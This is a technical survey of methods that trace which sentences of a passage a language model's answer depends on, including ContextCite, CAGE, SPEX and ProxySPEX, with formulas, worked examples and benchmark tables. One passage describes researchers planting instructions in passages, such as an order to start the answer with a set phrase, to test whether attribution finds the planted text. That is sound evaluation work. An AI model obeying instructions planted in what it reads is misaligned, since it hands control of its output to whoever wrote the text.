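Training a model on masked text does not make a deletion test measure the effect of replacing one word with another. One model gave the same answer after "documentary" was changed to "romance". Even if it had been trained on masked text, a valid deletion test could still have given "documentary" a high score.

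## Which sentences a language model's answer depends on

In 2021, Ye and colleagues tested models that copied a short answer from a short passage. Language models generate their answers, often from whole articles, and many attribution methods for them score sentences instead of words.

Length is one reason for the change. HotpotQA passages average 42 sentences, while TyDi QA passages, which are entire Wikipedia articles, average about 166 and run as long as 872. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* checks how high token methods rank the answer word in the passage. Given a single piece of context, most methods usually ranked that word in their top ten. All of them struggled to do so as contexts grew longer, even though the model had often copied its answer from the text.

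A written answer can also contain several claims, so the user has to choose which one to explain. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) lets the user pick any unbroken stretch of the answer, called a statement. The number to explain is the probability that the model writes this statement, given the passage, the question and the part of the answer before it.

### Causing an answer and supporting it

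Contributive attribution identifies the sentences that caused a model to write a statement, while corroborative attribution identifies those that support the statement. A sentence that the model misreads can cause a false statement without supporting it. If the model learned the same fact in training, a sentence may support the statement without having caused it.

ContextCite is designed to identify the sentences that cause a model's answer. These are often the same sentences that HotpotQA labels as supporting facts, although that label means only that a sentence supports the answer. For example, one HotpotQA question asks for an artist who has worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, and the model Llama-3-8B answered Steven Wilson. ContextCite gave its four highest scores, all between 1.46 and 1.82, to sentences that a careful reader would also need. They include the sentence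 naming Wilson's album, the one giving its release date, and the one listing King Crimson among the artists he had worked with.

### How ContextCite works

ContextCite applies the idea behind LIME to sentences:

1. Split the passage into d sentences.
2. Keep or remove each sentence with a probability of one half, and write the result as a list v, with vᵢ = 1 if sentence i stays and vᵢ = 0 if it goes.
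3. Run the model on what is left and record f(v), the probability of its original statement. The model does not write a new answer.
4. Convert this probability to y = log[ f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ]. A probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, but y can take any value, which suits a linear fit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 32 times, and choose the weights w and the constant b that minimise

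Σ (y − b − Σ wᵢvᵢ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i. The λ term penalizes every nonzero weight, so most weights end up at exactly zero. The fit needs this penalty because there are so few runs. In one of the paper's examples, about the weather in Antarctica, the passage has 98 sentences. 32 runs cannot determine 98 independent weights, but they can determine a few large ones if the rest are zero. Two sentences accounted for nearly all of the change in probability, and removing both changed it by about the sum of their separate effects.

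According to a known result on sparse regression, the number of runs needed grows with k × log(d), where d is the total number of sentences and k is the number that matter. If k stays the same, going from HotpotQA's 42 sentences to TyDi QA's 166 requires about 37 per cent more runs. Leave-one-out, which removes each sentence in turn, would need about four times as many runs for TyDi QA as for HotpotQA.

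Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives every pattern of removals equal weight. On average, it removes half of the passage. It removes only whole sentences, which weakens the out-of-distribution objection, but removing one sentence can change the meaning of another. Suppose the first sentence of a passage is about where John lives, the second is about where Charlie lives, and the third is about how "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is removed, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

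Cohen-Wang and colleagues also scored single words, on questions from DROP. These scores predicted the effects of removal less well than sentence scores did. The researchers suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, or that words depend on each other too strongly for a linear model to capture.

### Two measures

The top-k log-probability drop removes the k highest-scoring sentences and measures how much less likely the original statement becomes:

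drop = log p(statement | full passage) − log p(statement | passage without the top k)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the drop is log 9, or about 2.2. A larger drop is better.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. It takes several random removals, predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the sentences that remain, and compares the order of these predictions with the order of the actual probabilities. Here is an invented passage with three sentences, A, B and C, to which a method has given scores of 3, 1 and 0.5:

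| Sentences kept | Predicted (sum of scores) | Predicted rank | Actual probability | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.0 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
| A and C | 3.5 | 2 | 0.85 | 1 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 3 | 0.10 | 3 |
| B | 1.0 | 4 | 0.04 | 5 |
| C | 0.5 | 5 | 0.06 | 4 |

The LDS is Spearman's rank correlation, which for m removals with no ties is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (m × (m² − 1))

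Four of the ranks are off by one, so the LDS is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8. The method wrongly scored B above C. Swapping those two scores would raise the LDS to 1 but leave the top-1 drop unchanged, because A has the highest score either way. The LDS can also miss errors, because it uses only the order of the predictions. Multiplying every score by 100 would not change it.

### Results on HotpotQA and TyDi QA

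Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with four simpler ways of scoring a sentence: the attention its words receive, the size of the gradient at its words, its similarity in meaning to the statement, and leave-one-out. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of HotpotQA, TyDi QA and a set of news articles to summarise. With only 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat all four on both measures, for Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. More removals, up to 256, could improve it further. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

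Thirty-two runs were enough to match or beat a method that needs 42 runs for an average HotpotQA passage and 166 for a TyDi QA article. These runs still take about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, but they can happen in parallel and be reused for every statement in the answer.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, later compared ContextCite with three newer methods. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out with fewer computations. TracLLM uses a guided search to apply similar removals to long texts, and TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar internal states of the model. The table gives the LDS of each:

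| Method | TyDi QA: Llama 3 8B | TyDi QA: Qwen3 8B | TyDi QA: Qwen3 32B | HotpotQA: Llama 3 8B | HotpotQA: Qwen3 8B | HotpotQA: Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

ContextCite leads in every column, but it learns its scores from random removals, which the LDS also uses to test them. Trinh and colleagues point out, as Ju and colleagues did about deletion tests, that each measure favours methods that resemble it. The top-1 drop likewise favours leave-one-out, since no method can beat exact leave-one-out scores on it. On HotpotQA, AttriBoT's top-1 drop was about twice ContextCite's with Qwen3 8B but little more than half of ContextCite's with Llama 3 8B. The Llama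 result suggests that AttriBoT's shortcuts made it somewhat less accurate, or that the methods did not explain exactly the same answers.

A better check is to plant the cause of an answer and see whether the method finds it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in passages, such as an order to begin the answer with a particular phrase, and kept the cases where the model obeyed. For Llama-3-8B, ContextCite gave its highest score to the planted text in 90 of 91 cases. For Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90 per cent of 20 handwritten instructions and 85 per cent of 22 program-optimised ones. These results are strong, though an instruction that controls the whole answer is easier to find than one fact among several.

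In one of the failures, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a war protester's self-immolation, not to the planted text. The model still refused after the researchers removed the planted text.

### Tracing influence through written reasoning

When ContextCite traces a statement back to the passage, it holds fixed whatever the model wrote before that statement, so it can miss a sentence the statement depends on. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the birth date from the passage has little effect on the age, because the age follows from the year the model has already written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this as a likely failure, and it matters more for models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

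Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a remedy called CAGE. It runs an existing attribution method on every sentence the model writes and scores the influence of both the passage and the model's own earlier sentences. It then sets negative scores to zero, rescales the rest so that the influences on each written sentence add up to 1, and follows every path back to the passage. With these influences in a grid A, the total influence is

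Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, A holds direct influence, A² holds influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on.

For the example about age, let the passage contain the birth date (P1) and today's date (P2), and let the model write the birth year (G1) and then the age (G2). The scores are invented:

| Influence on the age (G2) | Birth date (P1) | Today's date (P2) |
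|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0 | 0.3 |
| Through the birth year (G1), which has an influence of 0.7 on G2 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| Total | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The direct scores leave out the birth date altogether, while the graph makes it the main source.

Walker and Ewetz tested five attribution methods, with and without the graph, on arithmetic word problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. Their coverage measure counts a sentence of the original problem as found if it gets between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. The graph improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average and 134 per cent at most, but coverage without it was low. With the method that blanks out sentences one at a time, the graph raised coverage for Llama 3 8B from 0.26 to 0.44, so most of the original sentences still fell outside the range.

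They also deleted sentences in order of their scores on these problems, a fact-listing task and MorehopQA, which is the closest of the three to reading comprehension. One MorehopQA question requires finding the director of a film and then counting the letters between the first and last letters of her first name. The graph did better in all 80 comparisons they report in the main text, by 11 per cent on average on MorehopQA and the fact-listing task and by 16 per cent on arithmetic. They did not compare it with ContextCite. *Tokengeist* (2026) combined the two ideas for conversations by applying ContextCite again at each earlier turn, which improved every measure for every model tested.

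The rescaling in CAGE can give the prompt too much credit. Because the influences on each sentence must add up to 1, the passage and question always receive all the credit between them, even if the model knew the answer without reading them.

### Fewer runs of the model

Computing exact leave-one-out scores for n parts of a text takes n runs of the model. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all n scores with a number of runs that does not depend on n.

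The method fades a part out gradually instead of removing it. A number wᵢ between 0 (present) and 1 (gone) reduces the attention that the model can give to part i. The model's output changes smoothly with w, so its value with part i gone can be written as a Taylor series, the sum of the starting value, a first-order term, a second-order term and so on. A single backward pass gives the first-order terms for all n parts. The higher-order terms are harder to compute, and the second-order ones require Hᵢᵢ for every part, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to w.

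A simplified version of their method multiplies this grid by a list g of random signs, each +1 or −1, which one specialised run can do without computing the whole grid. Then for every part i

gᵢ × (Hg)ᵢ = Hᵢᵢ + Σ gᵢgⱼHᵢⱼ, over all j other than i

The unwanted terms in the sum are as often positive as negative, so they cancel out when we average over several random lists. Each run therefore improves the estimates for all n parts at once. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of signs, which lets them handle the third and higher terms too.

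To get every score within an error proportional to ε, the method needs on the order of √log(1/ε) / ε runs. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about 14 times as many runs. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only this type of run can do better by more than a constant factor. The result assumes stability, meaning that the higher terms shrink quickly. Each run also takes more computation than an ordinary one.

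Their only experiment used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and 12 short paragraphs, one of which contained the answer, the colour that a heated coating turns. They call it a proof of concept and note that computing 12 scores directly may be faster. The terms did shrink over the four orders they measured. But they scored the paragraph containing the answer exactly and kept it present in all these measurements, so the experiment does not show that the terms shrink in the same way for the effect of the most important paragraph.

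### When the model already knows the fact

All of these methods measure the effect of removing text, but a language model may be able to answer without it. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.95 with a sentence and 0.05 without it, removing the sentence lowers the log-probability by 2.94. If the model also learned the fact in that sentence during training, and the probability falls only to 0.93, the drop is 0.02.

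Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that users may find this behaviour unintuitive, and one of their examples may illustrate it. Given a Wikipedia article, Llama-3-8B correctly named the Liberal Party of Australia as the party of the politician Robert Askin. The highest sentence score was 0.039, compared with 1.82 in the King Crimson example. This could be because the model already knew the answer, or because the article mentioned the party so often that removing half of its sentences never removed every mention.

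To control what the models had learned, Trinh and colleagues compared three base models with copies that they had trained further on cybersecurity documents. They asked 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six segments of text. Three segments came from those documents, so the copies might already have learned their content. The other three came from documents that the copies had never been trained on.

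Their measures use the accuracy of the answers, not their probability. The gain is how much the full text raises the base model's accuracy above its accuracy with no text, and two ratios compare the k highest-scoring segments with it:

utility = (accuracy with the top k only − accuracy with no text) / gain

removal impact = (accuracy with the full text − accuracy without the top k) / gain

The base-model context attribution score (BCS) is √(utility × removal impact). Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of questions right with no text, 60 with all of it, 55 with only the top segments and 50 with everything except those segments. The full text adds 20 points. The top segments alone add 15, so the utility is 15/20 = 0.75. Removing them from the full text loses 10, so the removal impact is 10/20 = 0.5. The BCS is √(0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 0.61.

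Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) compares how a method ranks the segments for the base model and for the trained copy. It takes the share of segments that the two top-1 lists have in common, then the two top-2 lists and so on, and averages these shares with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of the other two measures:

APS = 2 × BCS × CAC / (BCS + CAC)

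These are the results when k is 3:

| Method | Llama 3 8B: BCS | Llama 3 8B: CAC | Qwen3 8B: BCS | Qwen3 8B: CAC | Qwen3 32B: BCS | Qwen3 32B: CAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

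TracLLM was best at finding useful segments overall, but its rankings were among the least consistent. APS ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 here, and no method did well on both parts. After the extra training, the three methods that rely on the probability of the answer gave lower scores, while the scores from TokenShapley, which relies on the model's internal states, changed only slightly.

TracLLM's rankings before and after training agreed little more than two random orderings of six segments would, which have an average CAC of about 0.31. The extra knowledge might explain this, but so might noise in the method or unrelated effects of the training. Running each method twice on the same model, and again on a copy trained on unrelated documents, would separate these causes.

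The BCS figures look noisy too. For three of the four methods, every utility and removal impact for Llama is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that the text raised that model's accuracy very little, so the ratios have a tiny denominator. With TracLLM, removing the top segment eliminated 75 per cent of Llama's gain, but removing the top two eliminated only 38 per cent.

In a final test, Trinh and colleagues used the scores to guess whether each segment came from the training documents. They assumed, roughly, that the model already knew a segment if removing it had little effect. The best source separation precision, the share of correct guesses, was 0.52, compared with 0.5 by chance. The rule doesn't work because a segment can also score low if it is irrelevant or repeats what another segment contains.

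### Whether a low score is a mistake

Trinh and colleagues treat the changed scores as a failure. They distinguish what a segment's text contributes from what the knowledge in it contributes, and they want a high score for any segment whose knowledge helps the model answer correctly, even if the model could find that knowledge elsewhere. In their example, a page of documentation correctly states that a command works in one version of a programming library. A system that discards low-scoring text might remove this page because the model had already learned the fact, and the user would lose a way to check the answer.

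One reply is that a near-zero score is correct if the score is meant to measure what the text caused. *Did the Model Use That?* defines influence in this way, counting a piece of information as an influence on an answer if the model gives that answer with the information present and in at most one of four attempts without it. The paper argues that if a user suggests an answer the model would have given anyway, the model has independently confirmed the suggestion, and crediting the user would hide this. On this view, CAC penalises methods for being right, because training a model on a document reduces the effect of showing it the document again, and a causal method should therefore rank that document lower.

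The reply seems right about causes, and ContextCite was presented only as a way to find them. But it does not help someone who wants to know which sentence to read to check the answer. That person needs a sentence that supports the answer, and a method can be designed to find one. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) do this in *Jevidence* for models that choose among fixed answers without writing text. They trained a simple linear formula to predict leave-one-out effects from attention weights, then compared its choices with evidence that people had marked in seven datasets, including HotpotQA.

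The formula's top choice matched the evidence people had marked more often than leave-one-out's did on 20 of 24 models, even though the formula was trained on leave-one-out's results. The two methods did about equally well where one sentence could change the answer, and the formula did better where the evidence appeared twice or the model could answer without the text. The formula added 2 to 7 per cent to the time of an answer, while ContextCite with 128 removals took 68 to 88 times as long. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, agreement with human marks is not evidence of faithfulness, but Cheng and colleagues aimed to find evidence for the answer rather than the model's reasons for giving it.

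Asking the model what it relied on does not work well yet. In *Did the Model Use That?*, eleven leading models had to state whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answer. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on suggestions that had influenced the answer and on those that had not, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how such reports arise. After a model had answered, they changed or removed its stored computations for the document and then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge. This never changed the report, but swapping in the stored computations for the question and answer from another run did. The model therefore seems to base its report on information stored while it was answering, without consulting the document again.

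### Telling memory from reading

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal states whether an answer came from memory or from the passage.

To get examples with a known source, they took names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether the model could supply each name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so that the model had to use its memory. If it could not, they left the name in, so that the model had to read it. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main probe is

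p(memory) = σ( w · Σ αₗhₗ + b )

where hₗ is the model's internal state at layer l, αₗ is the weight of that layer, and σ turns the result into a probability. It learns α, w and b from the examples.

The probe's F1, averaged over the two sources, was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first word of the answer and 0.96 at the end of the name. A classifier that saw only the wording of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains some but not most of the probe's performance. Without further training, the probe was right on 92 to more than 99 per cent of SQuAD questions that the model could not answer from memory, and on a similar share of questions from WebQuestions, which have no passage. Those last two results are weak evidence on their own, because a probe that only detected whether there was a passage would do just as well.

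Brink and colleagues paired questions that the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe still attributed 92 per cent of the answers to memory. In a harder version, the irrelevant passage contained the correct answer in an unrelated context. The probe's accuracy fell to 72 per cent, so it responds partly to the mere presence of the answer in the text.

They also gave the model questions that it could answer from memory, together with passages that contained the answers. Removal scores approach zero in this situation, but the probe attributed 87.1 per cent of the answers to the passage. The true figure may be lower, given how the probe reacts to passages that contain the answer, and nobody knows the correct label when both sources are available. If the probe is even roughly right, the models were usually using the sentence even though they could have answered without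 it. A low removal score would then correctly show that the answer did not need the sentence, but it would not show that the model had ignored it.

The difference matters when someone edits the fact in the passage. Suppose two models have learned that Askin was a Liberal, and the edited passage places him in the Labor Party. The one that doesn't use the passage would still answer Liberal, but the one that does might switch to Labor. Deleting the original sentence would have changed neither model's answer, so that sentence would have scored near zero for both.

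Brink and colleagues ran a test of this type with short statements that contradicted facts the model had learned. The probe used the model's internal states to identify whether the model's answer followed the statement or its memory, with an average F1 of 0.77 to 0.81. An earlier probe, trained on such conflicts, scored 0.64 to 0.76. But the new probe read those states after the model had processed the altered fact, which Ye and colleagues' test does not allow.

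## Interactions among many sentences

ContextCite gives each sentence its own score. But a HotpotQA answer may depend on two sentences together, and some passages state the same fact twice. A method has to score groups of sentences as well as single ones to tell these two cases apart.

### The number of groups

With n sentences, the number of groups of up to d sentences grows roughly as n to the power d. The table compares a 20-sentence passage with an average HotpotQA passage and a long one.

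| Sentences | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | About 22,000 |
| 42 | 861 | 11,480 | About 975,000 |
| 128 | 8,128 | 341,376 | About 276 million |

Earlier methods listed every group of sentences before scoring any. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, note that an existing benchmark for such methods included at most 20 features. In their own tests, the best of these methods could handle groups of four in passages of up to 15 sentences, groups of three in passages of up to 31, and pairs in passages of up to 63.

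Many of these methods compute an interaction index. For a pair, an index averages the four-part sum over every possible background, meaning every set of other sentences that could be visible, whereas Archipelago uses only two. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write the general rule for a group S and a background T as

Δ(S, T) = Σ over every part L of S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(T with L added)

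where v is the model's output when only the listed sentences are visible.

The Banzhaf interaction index is the average of the four-part sum over all backgrounds, while the Shapley interaction index averages the sum within each background size and then across sizes. Suppose an answer requires all of four sentences, so that the output is 1 with all four and 0 otherwise. Any pair has four backgrounds, since each of the other two sentences can be visible or hidden. The four-part sum is 1 when both of those other sentences are visible and 0 in the other three cases, so the Banzhaf index is 1/4. The Shapley index is 1/3, because the backgrounds come in three sizes (zero, one or two visible sentences) and the average is 1 for the largest size and 0 for the other two. Computing either index exactly for a passage of n sentences takes 2ⁿ runs of the model.

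### When an answer requires both sentences, and when either is enough

SPEX avoids listing the groups by writing the model's output in a different form. Let mᵢ = 1 if sentence i is visible and 0 if it is masked, and let f(m) be the output for that mask. Any such function equals a Fourier sum over groups:

f(m) = Σ over every group S of F(S) × (−1)^(number of visible sentences in S)

The coefficient F(S) is an average over all the masks, with the same signs:

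F(S) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ over every mask m of f(m) × (−1)^(number of visible sentences in S)

One HotpotQA question asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. In one version of the passage, the first sentence identifies him as Thom Yorke and the second gives Yorke's date of birth, so the model needs both to answer. In another version, each of the two sentences gives the answer, so either is enough. The output is 1 if the model can answer and 0 if it cannot.

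| Visible sentences | Output when the answer requires both | Output when either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the answer requires both, only the last row counts towards the coefficients. Two sentences of the pair are visible there, so the sign is positive and the joint coefficient is 1/4. If either sentence is enough, the two middle rows count negatively and the last row positively, which gives (−1 − 1 + 1)/4 = −1/4. The other coefficients follow in the same way:

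| Quantity | The answer requires both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of the empty group | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Coefficient of the first sentence | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Coefficient of the second sentence | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Coefficient of the pair | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Leave-one-out score of each sentence | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each sentence | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction of the pair | 1 | −1 |

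A negative coefficient for a single sentence means that the sentence counts in favor of the answer, because making the sentence visible reverses the sign of its term and raises the output. Multiplying a coefficient by (−2)^|S|, where |S| is the number of sentences in the group, turns it into a Banzhaf index, which is easier to interpret.

When either of two sentences is enough to answer the question, leave-one-out gives both zero, because the model can still answer from the other. A user might conclude that the model ignored both. Shapley values avoid that mistake, but they are the same whether the model needs both sentences or just one of them. Only the joint coefficient shows whether the sentences complement or duplicate each other.

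### How SPEX finds the important groups

A passage of 100 sentences has 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, so SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that these belong to small groups of sentences. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence for the first assumption. It examined 20 inputs for each combination of language model and dataset, and found that nearly all interactions were close to zero.

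The search then has four steps:

1. SPEX sorts the groups into 256 bins. It gives each sentence a random string of eight binary digits. A group's bin has a 1 in each position where an odd number of its sentences have a 1.
2. It runs the model on 256 matching masks. From the outputs it can compute the sum of the coefficients in each bin without knowing any of them separately. If a bin holds only one large coefficient, the sum is close to that coefficient.
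3. To find out which group the coefficient belongs to, it repeats the runs with certain sentences switched, so that visible ones become masked and masked ones visible. A switch reverses the sign of a coefficient if the group contains an odd number of the switched sentences. The pattern of reversals identifies the group.
4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from their bins and looks for more. It uses three independent sortings, so two large coefficients that share a bin in one sorting will probably be apart in another.

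The third step uses the error-correcting code. If seven sentences are numbered from 1 to 7 in binary, each of the three digits gets its own switch. A switch affects the sentences with a 1 in its digit, so the first switch affects sentences 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the coefficient belongs to sentence 6 alone, which is 110 in binary, its sign reverses for the first and second switches but not the third, and reading each reversal as 1 and each non-reversal as 0 gives the sentence's number.

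Three switches are too few to identify pairs. Sentences 3 (011) and 5 (101) together produce the same pattern as sentence 6 (110), because the third switch affects both and the two reversals cancel. Kang and colleagues take their switches from a BCH code, which engineers use to correct errors in transmitted data. The code gives every group of up to five sentences a different pattern. SPEX can identify a group even when some signs are wrong, as long as the size of the group plus the number of wrong signs is no more than five. For example, it can identify a pair with three wrong signs.

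For a passage of 37 to 92 sentences, the code requires 35 switches. Including the unswitched masks, the method needs 36 × 256 × 3 = 27,648 runs of the model, 864 times as many as ContextCite with 32 removals. The number of runs grows slowly with passage length, from 21,504 for 20 parts to 43,008 for 1,000, and they can all happen in parallel.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if there are many important groups. Repetition could cause this. If ten sentences each state the answer, all 1,023 non-empty groups of those sentences have the same small coefficient, −1/1,024, so SPEX has no large coefficient to find.

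### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs by using another regularity. They observed that when a large group has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. When they removed one member from a group with one of the largest coefficients, the remaining group also had one of the largest coefficients more than 80 per cent of the time for a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They did not report this for HotpotQA or DROP. Both two-sentence cases above have this structure, since the pair and the single sentences all have coefficients of the same size.

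ProxySPEX masks parts of the input at random, runs the language model, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. Gradient-boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They suit this structure because they build a combination one feature at a time. The fitted trees approximate the language model and are faster to run, and ProxySPEX computes their Fourier coefficients exactly.

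For the answer that requires both sentences, one tree is enough. It first asks whether sentence 1 is visible and returns 0 if not. Otherwise it asks whether sentence 2 is visible and returns 1 or 0. At each question, the procedure takes the coefficients of the "masked" branch and the "visible" branch. Half their sum stays with the same group, and half their difference goes to the group with the new sentence added:

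| Group | After the question about sentence 2 | After the question about sentence 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 | (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4 |
| Sentence 2 | (0 − 1)/2 = −1/2 | (0 − 1/2)/2 = −1/4 |
| Sentence 1 | – | (0 − 1/2)/2 = −1/4 |
| Both | – | (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4 |

The last column matches the coefficients calculated directly from the outputs. For real inputs, ProxySPEX fits hundreds or thousands of trees, adds up their coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough for the sentiment and captioning tasks. On those tasks, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to predict the model's outputs equally well.

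In simulations, the trees did worse on functions with a few large groups and no important subgroups. They also replace the model with an approximation, so any error in the trees carries over to the scores. Thies and colleagues address this with ProxySHAP, which splits the index into two parts:

index of the model = index of the trees + index of the trees' errors

The first part is exact, and ProxySHAP estimates the second from the same model runs. The correction usually helps for single features, but for larger groups the estimate becomes so noisy that it can make the result worse. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts. Across 54 datasets of several kinds, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX. Where the true indices were available, error was measured as the distance from them, so most of the comparison concerns how accurately each method computes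 an index, not whether the index is a good explanation.

### Predicting masked outputs on HotpotQA and DROP

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 100 examples from each dataset with the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The parts were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP, and a token for unknown words replaced any that were masked. As in ContextCite, the output f was based on the probability of the model's original answer, and the model did not write new ones.

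The main measure was R², the share of the variation in f that an explanation predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ(predicted − actual)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and always predicting the average gives an R² of 0. In both two-sentence cases above, the best formula without a joint term has an R² of 2/3, and adding that term raises it to 1. Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 random masks per example. "All groups" is the best result from a method that lists every group up to some size, and "single scores" is the best result from a method that scores each part separately.

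| Dataset and number of parts | SPEX | All groups | Single scores | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | – | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 64–127 | 0.51 | – | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| DROP, 128–255 | 0.67 | – | 0.43 | 0.14 |
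| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | – | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.55 | – | 0.48 | −0.23 |

SPEX predicted masked outputs better than single scores in every row, which is good evidence that interactions matter on both datasets. Where both could run, SPEX did about as well as listing all the groups, so its advantage over that method is speed. SHAP's negative figures are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because Shapley values add up to the output on the full text and, as Kang and colleagues point out, are not meant to predict outputs under random masks.

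The 0.87 in the first row is probably too high. A passage of 13 sentences has only 8,192 possible masks, fewer than the 21,504 runs that SPEX's design allows, so many of the masks used to test the explanation were probably also used to fit it. Long passages don't have this problem, but on them SPEX left between a third and a half of the variation unexplained.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on 50 HotpotQA examples with 64 to 128 sentences and 50 DROP examples with 256 to 512 words. They name Llama models with 8 billion parameters in the main text, but the 3-billion model from the earlier study in the appendix. Across these and two other datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs about 15 to 25 per cent better than a sparse linear fit like ContextCite's. For an input of n sentences or words, it used at most 8 × n × log₂(n) model runs, or 3,072 for 64 sentences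 and 7,168 for 128.

### Removing the top parts and matching human marks

Both studies also removed the r parts that each explanation predicted would matter most:

removal effect = |f(full text) − f(text without the r parts)| / |f(full text)|

Joint scores should help when either of two sentences is enough for the answer. Leave-one-out gives no reason to remove both, but the joint coefficient shows that removing both would change the output. On inputs of 32 to 63 parts, SPEX beat every other method on both HotpotQA and DROP, and on longer inputs it beat the methods that score each part separately. With the same number of runs, though, SPEX did no better than the linear fit on either dataset. Removing the parts that Butler and colleagues chose with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing those chosen by the linear fit.

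The denominator makes the size of these effects hard to interpret. Since f is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, it is close to zero when the model is confident. The removal effect is 68 if the probability of a one-token answer falls from 0.99 to 0.5, but only 1 if the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A few very confident answers could therefore dominate an average.

For HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues also compared the groups with the supporting facts, the sentences that people had marked as necessary. They took each method's ten highest-ranked groups and averaged the share of marked sentences in each. For example, a pair with one marked sentence counts as 0.5. SPEX scored higher than two methods that list all groups of up to three sentences, whatever the number of runs. In one passage of 128 sentences, its top group of three was exactly the three marked sentences.

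This tests plausibility, since people marked what a reader should use. It also ignores the signs of the coefficients, so a pair of sentences that duplicate each other counts as much as a pair that the answer requires. The highest possible score also varies between questions. If people marked only two sentences, at most three groups can consist entirely of marked sentences, so even a perfect list of ten would score below 1.

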